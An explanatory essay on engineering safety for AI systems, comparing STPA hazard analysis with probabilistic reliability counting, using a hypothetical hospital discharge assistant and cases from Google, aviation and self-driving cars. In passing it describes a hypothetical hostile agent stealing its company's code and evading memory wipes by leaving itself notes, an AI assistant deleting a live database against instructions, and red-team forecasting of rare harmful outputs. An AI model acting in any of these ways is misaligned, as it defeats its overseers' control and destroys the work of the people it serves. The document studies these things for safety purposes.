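Kroll and colleagues see benchmark scores for fairness, safety or alignment as facts about a component. They consider good scores necessary for responsible design, but not enough to establish safety. Boeing relied on similar evidence for the 737 MAX, telling regulators that a new subsystem's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient. The MAX version had important differences that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and after fatal crashes regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it took a model's score on medical exam questions as evidence of how well the model would work for patients at home.

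This view is compatible with measurement. Kroll and colleagues say that engineers can operationalise a property such as robustness for a component or for the whole system, and they complain that AI developers mostly do it for components. Dobbe objects that training makes a model's bad outputs less probable but never rules them out, and that the quantity developers optimise merges many dangerous situations into one number without describing any of them. He concludes that engineers should expect the model to fail sometimes and should concentrate on what happens after it does.

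### The four steps of STPA

Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, proposes STPA for a system that would answer military planners' questions about orders more than 100 pages long. He notes that developers have many principles, benchmarks and toolkits, but no obvious way to tell which ones matter for a particular use. STPA addresses this by starting from the possible losses and working back to what could cause them. The invented hospital-discharge assistant is the same kind of system, and the details below are illustrative.

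The first step is to agree on losses and hazards. Suppose the hospital refuses to accept two losses: a patient suffers an injury or death that treatment would have prevented, or an outsider reads a patient's medical information. The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the service that could lead to either loss. One hazard is that a patient at home has warning signs and no clinician knows. The analysts can describe this hazard without mentioning the model. It doesn't always lead to a loss, because many fevers pass without treatment, and it can last for hours, which gives the hospital time to act. The corresponding constraint is that a clinician must know about every patient with warning signs. A second constraint is that the hospital must notice and correct any case where no clinician knows.

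The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what they learn in return.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set the nurse line's hours and approve new versions of the model | Monthly complaints and staffing costs |
| Digital team | Writes the assistant's instructions | Samples of conversations |
| Assistant | Answers patients and refers them to the nurse line | Patients' messages and discharge summaries |
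| Nurses | Advise callers and send for a doctor or an ambulance | What callers tell them |

Some useful feedback is missing from the right-hand column. The digital team doesn't hear when managers change the nurse line's hours, and the assistant gets no information about whether a patient rang or a nurse answered. Such gaps seem to be common. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that most of the company's software developers design the control path thoughtfully but spend much less time, if any, on the feedback path.

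Dobbe's four conditions for a controller help explain why the gaps matter. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. The assistant has a goal but can act only by sending text. It can observe patients only through what they type. Its model of the service comes from the digital team's instructions, which state that the nurse line is open at all hours.

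In the third step, analysts ask how each control action could create a hazard. There are four types of unsafe control action, and the table applies them to referring a patient to the nurse line.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide the action | The assistant doesn't refer a patient who describes a fever and a weeping wound |
| The controller provides it and this creates a hazard | The assistant refers a patient when no nurse is on duty, or refers so many patients with trivial questions that urgent callers can't get through |
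| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant asks eight questions before giving the number, and the patient gives up after five |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant removes the number from the screen when the patient changes the subject, although the fever continues |

The same questions apply to a model that might be hostile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to steal its code. The team in charge could fail to shut the agent down during a theft, shut it down too late, shut it down when there was no theft, or leave it off for too long. In another example, one part of the software wipes the agent's memory between tasks, but the company's file store keeps whatever the agent saves. The agent could get round the wipe by leaving notes for itself, even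 if both the wipe and the file store were working properly.

The fourth step is to build loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen or why a safe one might not work. The controller may decide badly, its feedback may be wrong or missing, its instruction may never arrive, or the process may not respond properly to the instruction.

In a hypothetical case, a patient who had bowel surgery six days ago tells the assistant at 11 pm that he feels hot and can't stop shivering. The assistant replies at once that these can be signs of a serious infection and that he should ring the nurse line now, and it gives the correct number. In March, however, managers stopped staffing the line after 10 pm. They told the wards but forgot to tell the digital team. A recording asks the patient to ring back at eight, so he assumes that it can wait and goes to bed, and by morning he is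 in intensive care with sepsis.

The assistant followed its instructions. Reviewers would have counted its answer as harmless under both definition A and definition B in the measurement example. A more capable model with the same instructions might well have given the same answer. The telephone system also worked, and the patient did what the hospital told him.

The assistant must therefore not send a patient with warning signs to a service that nobody is answering. Several measures would help enforce this constraint without requiring a different model. Engineers could have the telephone system signal when no nurse is logged in, so that the assistant gives the on-call doctor's number instead. That signal could fail, so the on-call doctor should ring any patient who hasn't spoken to a clinician within 30 minutes of a referral. Managers should also need the digital team's confirmation before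 changing the line's hours.

Google had an outage with a similar structure in 2021, which its engineers describe in an article for the computing association USENIX. An automatic tool reduced the computing quota of any program that consistently used less than its share. The tool received far too low a usage figure for one critical service and, as designed, calculated a quota well below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could stop a mistaken cut, but no one received notice of this one. The system stayed in a hazardous state for weeks until the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

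The usage figure was wrong, so this isn't a pure case of every part working. But engineers had worked hard on the tool's calculation and understood its input data less well. The case also supports the people who stress measurement, because a bad reading was enough to make an otherwise working controller fail.

### What practitioners made of FMEA and STPA

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies in the AI industry about whether methods like these would suit their work. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers, and all of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer first discussed each practitioner's current practice, then took about five minutes to introduce each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique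 as the example for STPA. After each introduction, the interviewer and practitioner spent ten minutes discussing how the method might apply to a system the practitioner had already assessed. The interviewer alternated which method came first.

Most practitioners began their existing assessments by thinking through possible harms, alone or in a group. They strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would both add useful structure. Several noticed that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. Many liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they stand to lose, although some worried that a diagram of control and feedback would misrepresent social relationships.

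They also doubted whether either method would work for a system with no defined use, such as a large language model or an image generator. The hospital can diagram a nurse line because it knows what its assistant is for. The developer of the underlying model may have thousands of customers and can't draw a diagram for each. Researchers have since adapted hazard analysis to image and code generators, but defining the use remains difficult.

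Company culture was another obstacle. One product manager thought a company would need to "hire an entirely new type of person" and change its incentives before engineers could do this work themselves. A researcher said it was very hard even to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA's second step requires.

The interviews are good evidence that practitioners wanted more structure and expected resistance, but they can't show that either method finds hazards that current practice misses. The practitioners had no expertise in safety engineering, gave first impressions, and had too little time to give proper feedback on loss scenarios. Most worked in North America, and four of the six companies were large multinationals. The interviews also ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so attitudes to language models may have changed.

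### Turning hazards into limits on an agent

An analysis can avoid the problem of undefined use by choosing a narrow use. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then sends a notification that reveals the reason for the change, although there is no attacker and each tool has worked correctly.

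Doshi and colleagues start from what each person values. They count a leak as a loss because the user values privacy, and a delay as a loss because the other people at the meeting value prompt notice. From these losses they derive two requirements: notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell everyone attending about a change. A model given these requirements as instructions will probably follow them most of the time, but that doesn't guarantee they will always be met.

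They therefore rewrite the requirements as rules that ordinary software can check. An email must exclude any data that is private to the person receiving it, and each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee. A program outside the agent would intercept every tool call before it ran and apply four kinds of rule:

- A blocklist stops unacceptable actions, such as passing private data to the email tool.
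- A mustlist requires certain actions, such as notifying each attendee after a change.
- An allowlist lets safe actions go ahead without asking the user.
- A confirmation rule makes the agent ask about unclear or high-stakes actions.

The program can apply these rules only if it has a record of which data are private and which tools can send information out. Doshi and colleagues propose that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, require labels with these details.

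They checked the idea with Alloy, a language for building formal models of software. Its analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but none when they were included. The agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants under the rules.

That result applies to a simplified model of the agent and to sequences within the chosen length. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the rules won't protect an appointment that someone has wrongly marked as public. It covers only hazards that somebody has identified.

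The approach would suit some of the hospital's constraints better than others. Software can easily check whether a nurse is logged in before the assistant gives out the number, but it would have more trouble enforcing the rule against changing a dose, because it would have to recognise the change in a freely worded answer. Doshi and colleagues recommend agents with specific tasks because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose one, and they accept that some high-stakes settings may not suit agents at all.

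### The organisation as part of the system

The most important mistake in the nurse line scenario was a staffing decision that managers didn't communicate. Kroll and colleagues think many disasters have causes of this kind. People in the organisation knew about the danger, but social, political or economic pressures kept anyone from acting. They describe six "unlearned lessons": organisations underestimate risk, reward the wrong things, rush constantly, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users.

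Several of these lessons apply to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but less well in the cold. Shuttles had come back from earlier flights with damaged O-rings. Because nothing worse had happened, engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the "normalization of deviance". The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the launch went ahead.

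The O-ring did fail, so Challenger wasn't an accident in which every component worked. But a better seal would have solved only part of the problem. Kroll and colleagues distinguish between letting people raise a concern and agreeing beforehand that the concern will be decisive. The engineers could object, but their objection didn't stop the launch.

At Silicon Valley Bank, a good measurement didn't lead to control. The bank's risk staff ran a stress test, which showed that rising interest rates would threaten its bonds. They responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

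Kroll and colleagues see the same patterns in AI companies. Their examples include safety reviewers who can't veto a release, research on harms that has to go through lawyers and publicists, and talk of a "race" that justifies short product cycles. They also discuss a medical chatbot that recommends an unsafe combination of drugs, where the blame falls on the nurse meant to check it. Rismani's interviews give some support, although Kroll and Smart also co-wrote that study. One ethics analyst said that product teams resisted fixing problems because they "just want to launch the product", and that the team assessing a component may have no power to act on what it finds.

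Their suggested remedies include protected channels for dissent, records that let investigators trace a decision, and drills for failures. Their best example from the software industry is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail. If it fails more than that, new features have to wait. Managers can often still override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

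Kroll and colleagues warn that adopting these practices is not enough. Documents can become "expensive but meaningless rituals", and an official critic achieves little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality. A hospital that appointed an AI safety lead would still need to let that person shut down the assistant when the nurse line was unstaffed.

Kroll and colleagues drew these lessons by starting with disasters and looking for their causes. But many organisations rush their work and discourage bad news without having a disaster, so these cases aren't enough to estimate how much either habit raises the risk. Kroll and colleagues also don't test whether their remedies reduce harm from AI. They reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself, as opposed to risk from the systems around it, but STPA doesn't require rejecting it. Mylius's diagram, for example, treats an agent that might steal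 code as one controller among several.

### What STPA leaves out

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. If the hospital's analysts wrote down 200 scenarios, managers couldn't tell from the list alone whether to start with the closed nurse line or with a patient who misreads a dose. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a presentation of the method, plots possible fixes by effort and impact. That is a sensible way to choose, but the impact of a fix is hard to judge without some idea of how often the problem would occur.

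Leveson and Thomas defend the omission by arguing that software and human failures don't happen at random, which engineers must assume to give a failure a probability. A mistaken instruction in the assistant will produce the same error every time the conditions for it arise. But the hospital could still count how often those conditions arise. If a tenth of the messages that describe warning signs came in after ten at night, managers would have a good reason to deal with the nurse line first. Other researchers go much further and want probabilities for AI failures in general.

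STPA also can't prove that the list is complete. Klein and colleagues describe the output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss, which overstates what the method can do. The four types are a thorough guide to how one control action can go wrong, but analysts apply them only to the actions in their diagram and the situations they think of. If the hospital's analysts had left the managers out of the diagram, they might never have asked who sets the nurse line's hours. Mylius listed 18 hazards for his agent but followed only one through, because he was demonstrating the method.

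The result of a system safety analysis depends on the analyst. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, and choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge. The practitioners in Rismani's study were unsure where to draw the boundary of a system. A measurement scientist would want two teams to analyse the same service separately and then compare their findings, much as Bean and colleagues had two reviewers read the same articles about benchmarks.

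The time an analysis takes is easier to estimate, at least at Google. Klein and colleagues report 26 hours of engineers' time for one analysis, while the USENIX article gives a figure of "engineer-weeks" for some of Google's most complex systems. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that curated training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 hours in total, and the presentation describes the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". These are modest amounts of time for a large company, but a hospital with no one experienced in the method would probably need more.

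### The evidence from Google

A pilot study at Google is the best-known reply to doubts that the effort is worthwhile. Mylius cites a 2021 report on it by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a Google service and identified defects. Falzone and Thomas judged that doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

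If the judgment is right, that is a good return, because two part-time engineers cost much less than a major outage. The pilot also counters the suspicion that STPA produces only diagrams, since the engineers found specific defects that other engineers could fix.

But the judgment was made after the incidents had happened, which limits what it can show. Someone who knows how a system failed can easily recognise the cause in a long list of scenarios. Before the incident, the same item might have been one of several hundred, not marked as urgent, and managers might have put off fixing it. The figure of four is also hard to interpret without knowing the total number of major incidents, because preventing four out of five would be a much greater achievement than preventing four out of forty.

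The result also doesn't show what two engineers could have found in the same five months with FMEA or an ordinary design review. Past incidents may be a poor guide to future ones. *The demon of the gaps*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, criticises treating the share of past incidents a technique would have prevented as its future benefit. The post instead describes such work as improving the odds that a system keeps running. On that view, the pilot is a reason to expect fewer outages, but it doesn't show how many fewer.

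Klein and colleagues describe a flaw that engineers found with STPA and fixed before it caused an incident. A system for Google Maps receives lists of closed roads from an outside supplier. It compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the changes to the map. Suppose an instruction to close 25th Street gets lost on the way. The next list still includes the closure, so the comparison finds no change and the system never resends the instruction. The map keeps showing the street as open, although every component is operating as designed.

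This case avoids the problem of hindsight, though nobody can know whether the instruction would ever have got lost. It is also a single success, which the engineers chose for a talk promoting the method.

Leveson and Thomas make the broader claim that in every comparison with older methods, analysts using STPA found all the same causes and many more, at much lower cost. They say that in some cases the analysts didn't know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA led them to its cause. This kind of test is fairer than the Google pilot. However, Leveson developed the method, and she and Thomas refer readers to presentations at workshops on STAMP and STPA, where successful projects are more likely to appear than failures.

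The Google cases concern outages and wrong maps, and neither shows that STPA would prevent injuries from a generative AI system. To test that, a hospital group could give two teams the same plan for a discharge assistant and the same number of hours to look for hazards, with one team using STPA and the other using the group's usual review. The group could then compare the hazards each team listed with the near misses and complaints from the assistant's first year.

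## The view that AI failures should be counted and given probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power estimate this by counting failures and calculating probabilities, and some researchers want AI developers to do the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the American aviation regulator has a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

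AI developers mostly publish an average success rate, but users also need to know how predictable and how serious the failures are. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks may fail on the same 10% every time, in which case its owner can give those tasks to somebody else. Or it may fail unpredictably. The failures may also range from a wrongly formatted date to a deleted file. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions.

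### Four dimensions of engineering reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found the same four concerns in each field. They turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
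- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded.
- Safety is how often it breaks the rules of its job and how much harm that does.

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always succeeds at six tasks out of ten and always fails at the other four, so p is either 1 or 0, and its score is 1. The other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, so its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. The metric is biased upwards when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that had a 50% chance of succeeding at every task would score 0.2 on average, although its true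 score is 0.

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85.

Predictability uses the Brier score, computed here as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that is 70% confident about everything with one that is 95% confident when it is right and 30% confident when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, their scores are 0.79 and 0.97. The first agent's confidence matches its success rate, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

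The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. But the safety score is also an average. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 8% of its tasks and one that commits a high-severity violation in 2% both score 0.98. The paper's separate counts of violations at each severity level are therefore more useful.

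### What the study of agents found

In March 2026 the same Princeton group told NIST, in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that the study covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It also corrects a mistake readers found in the calculation of outcome consistency.

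The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times. It also attempted reworded versions, versions with altered data formats, and versions in which tools failed with probability 0.2. Afterwards the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record of its actions for broken rules.

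Over 24 months of releases, overall engineering reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but surprisingly, many had more trouble with reworded requests. Newer models' average confidence matched their success rate more closely, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at distinguishing successes from failures. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

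High accuracy limits how low outcome consistency can be, so Rabanser and colleagues aren't quite right to say that their metrics are independent of accuracy. An agent with 95% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.95 − 1)², or 0.81, however its failures are distributed across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. At 70% accuracy, outcome consistency could be anything from 0.16 to 1, so the metric adds a lot of information that accuracy doesn't provide. It will add less as agents approach perfect scores on a benchmark.

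The study is also small in some respects. With 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. Each benchmark had only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another might have produced a different pattern. The finding that engineering reliability lags behind accuracy is fairly convincing for these agents on these two benchmarks, but the study doesn't estimate how often any agent fails at work.

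### Why a count needs a denominator

To estimate that, someone has to record how much the agent was used as well as how often it failed. In their September review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat this as the main obstacle to applying their discipline to AI. They say a claim about engineering reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration people are using. If the hospital changes the model or its instructions, the old failure rate may no longer apply.

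Their clearest example comes from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement, which is any time a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, while Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high.

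Failures also tend to come in clusters, which makes a trend less certain than it looks. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. Under the usual assumption that events are independent, the monthly change on a logarithmic scale was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, which suggests a real improvement. When Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation in the counts, the standard error rose to 0.016, and they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month, and that trend was still distinguishable from zero after the same adjustment.

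These data record disengagements rather than crashes, and they omit dangerous manoeuvres that nobody interrupts. Even so, they are better than any data on AI agents. Pan and colleagues describe collections of incident reports that help identify causes but can't be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed without incident. They would like companies to log failures together with hours of work or numbers of tool calls.

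### Multiplying along a chain of events

Some accidents are too rare to count directly. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear reactors, breaks such an accident into a chain of more common events, estimates the probability of each event given those before it, and multiplies these probabilities. The table does this for the hospital-discharge assistant after the nurse line problem has been fixed, and all its numbers are illustrative.

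| Event | Probability, given the events above |
|---|---|
| A message describes warning signs | 0.05 |
| No nurse is on duty when it arrives | 0.1 |
| The telephone system doesn't signal this, so the assistant gives the number of the closed line | 0.02 |
| The on-call doctor doesn't ring the patient | 0.05 |

The product is 0.000005, or 5 in a million messages. A hospital that received 200,000 messages a year would expect to miss one patient a year in this way.

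The phrase "given the events above" matters because an earlier failure can change the probability of a later one. If the on-call doctor works from a list that the same telephone system produces, the list is empty when the signal fails, so the last probability is 1, not 0.05. The hospital would then miss 20 patients a year. Analysts who tested the doctor's response on ordinary nights could find it excellent and still underestimate the number of missed patients by a factor of 20.

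*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, shows how large this error can be. In its example, three teams write separate versions of a program, and the versions vote, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong about the same input. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the probability of failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

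Copies of a generative AI model have even more in common than programs written by separate teams. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A hospital that used a second copy of its model to check the first one's answers could not multiply their error rates to get the chance that both are wrong.

The numbers in a chain can come from different sources. In the table, the hospital could take the first two from its records and the third from tests of the telephone system, but the fourth would be a guess until the service had run for a while. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think expert judgement will inevitably remain important in claims of this kind, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011).

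The safety score for agents is a similar calculation with two factors, the probability of a violation and its severity. Rabanser and colleagues took it from Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 definition of risk. They got the probability from the language model that reads the records, and chose the severity weights themselves. The score can show that one agent broke fewer rules than another on τ-bench. But a company couldn't predict its losses by multiplying the score by its number of customers, because a severity weight of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any amount of money or injury.

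### How much testing a small probability requires

Testers can avoid the problems of a chain by testing the whole system and counting its failures, but they need an enormous number of tests when failures are rare.

Suppose they run n conversations and see no failures. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

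(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean conversations therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million, the testers need about three million clean conversations. If one conversation fails, they need about 4.7 million in total.

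A failure rate of one in a million may not be safe for a popular chatbot. If 1.2 billion people use a service each week and each has one conversation, that rate would mean 1,200 failures a week. To show that the service will average less than one failure a week, testers would need 3.6 billion conversations without a failure, as many as its users have in three weeks.

Even that calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, the failure rate stays the same, the tests are independent, and the testers recognise every failure. If the testers run 3,000 prompts a thousand times each, they learn a great deal about those prompts, but for new prompts they may have little more than 3,000 independent tests, and the bound is nearer to 1 in 1,000. If they miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

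Butler and Finelli did similar calculations for the computers that fly aircraft. To meet a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, a computer must run for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000. Removing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement still takes too long. From one set of data, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

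A chatbot is easier to test quickly than a flight computer, which already handles ten or more inputs a second and can't be sped up much. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month could meet the same standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Chatbot testers can also run thousands of conversations at once. But, as Butler and Finelli warn, someone must decide whether each answer is right. At two minutes each, reading three million conversations would take 100,000 hours. An automatic grader would be quicker, but if it wrongly flagged one good conversation in 10,000, people would have to review about 300 false alarms and still wouldn't know which failures the grader had missed.

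Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that requirements for critical software often lie at or beyond the state of the art, and noted that developers don't usually demonstrate rigorously that they have met them. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels of reliability that scientific evidence can support "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but recognises that testers can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

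### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

The 3/n rule counts a prompt that would never produce a harmful answer the same as one that produces it once in a hundred attempts but did not this time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with a particular behaviour.

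They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to words.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ.
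4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to estimate the worst prompt among n, and convert its score back into a probability.

The straight line means that −log p follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 elicits it once in 100. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 2. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 1 at 10,000 prompts and 0.5 at 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 would then elicit the behaviour about one time in three, although a tester who tried each of the original 1,000 prompts once would probably not have seen it.

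Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared them with the worst prompt in much larger samples. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample size and model, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are a serious safety concern because they give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst.

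The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of them were wrong by less than one order, the rest were wrong by more than three on average, a factor of over a thousand. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, so they would make little difference to most decisions. Most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller and more realistic test looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases in that test, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

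The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts in use, and that the ten worst are far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues did not check a forecast against billions of real conversations, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Butler and Finelli had warned about this kind of extrapolation. Experiments can show that a statistical model is wrong at observable failure rates, but not that it is right at rates too low to observe. The forecasts are a good reason to look harder at an AI model that seems to be getting close to a dangerous behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that a model is safe.

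Researchers have since tried other ways to study rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which testers draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each one to correct for how much less likely the real model is to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would show no failures 95% of the time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches over prompts, partly because simulations of ordinary use can't measure a behaviour precisely when it is rare enough. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the model so that extreme-value forecasts of its risk become more accurate. An update that makes a task riskier doesn't count as an improvement, since otherwise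 a model could become predictable by failing more often.

### Whether the probabilities are worth having

Leveson doubts that calculations like these are the best way to understand risk, partly because software doesn't fail at random. Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect, but point out that its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its errors still occur at a rate that someone can estimate. This seems right, and generative AI models add further randomness. The objection is stronger when there is nothing to count and analysts have to guess, because multiplying a guess by three careful measurements gives a result that looks as precise as if they had measured everything.

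She also objects that chains of events leave out the connections between failures. Conditional probabilities can represent any connection, but only if the analysts know about it. In the hospital example, they have to notice that the signal and the doctor's list depend on the same telephone system before they can put a 1 in the table. Tracing who controls what, as in STPA, is a good way to find such connections.

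In Dobbe's summary of her lessons, high engineering reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Many supporters of counting accept this. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals. Pan and colleagues try to answer the objection by defining the system's function more broadly. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed, but they would count the outcome as a failure of the whole system.

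The wider definition makes the count more relevant but harder to produce. The hospital could count wrong answers from transcripts, but the patient who rang a closed nurse line had received a correct answer, so counting him would require telephone records and records of his later treatment. Some harms also depend on what an organisation does after an error. Dobbe describes a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. An error rate for the system would have been useful, but it wouldn't have shown that the families lacked a proper way to contest the accusation.

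The best argument for probabilities is that people have to choose between precautions. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) bases this argument on the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, which requires weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes. Ashmore argues that numbers help to show that risks have been reduced this far, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce them. He accepts that producing the numbers won't be practical for every system.

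Many of these choices don't need precise numbers. In the illustrative chain, giving the on-call doctor a separate list would reduce the number of missed patients from 20 a year to one. If the estimates were five times too high, the list would still prevent about four missed patients a year, and the hospital should probably pay for it. The hospital would have much more difficulty with a decision that depended on whether the assistant gave fatal advice once in 10 million messages or once in 100 million. At 200,000 messages a year, it would expect to wait 50 years for one such failure at the higher rate and 500 years at the lower.

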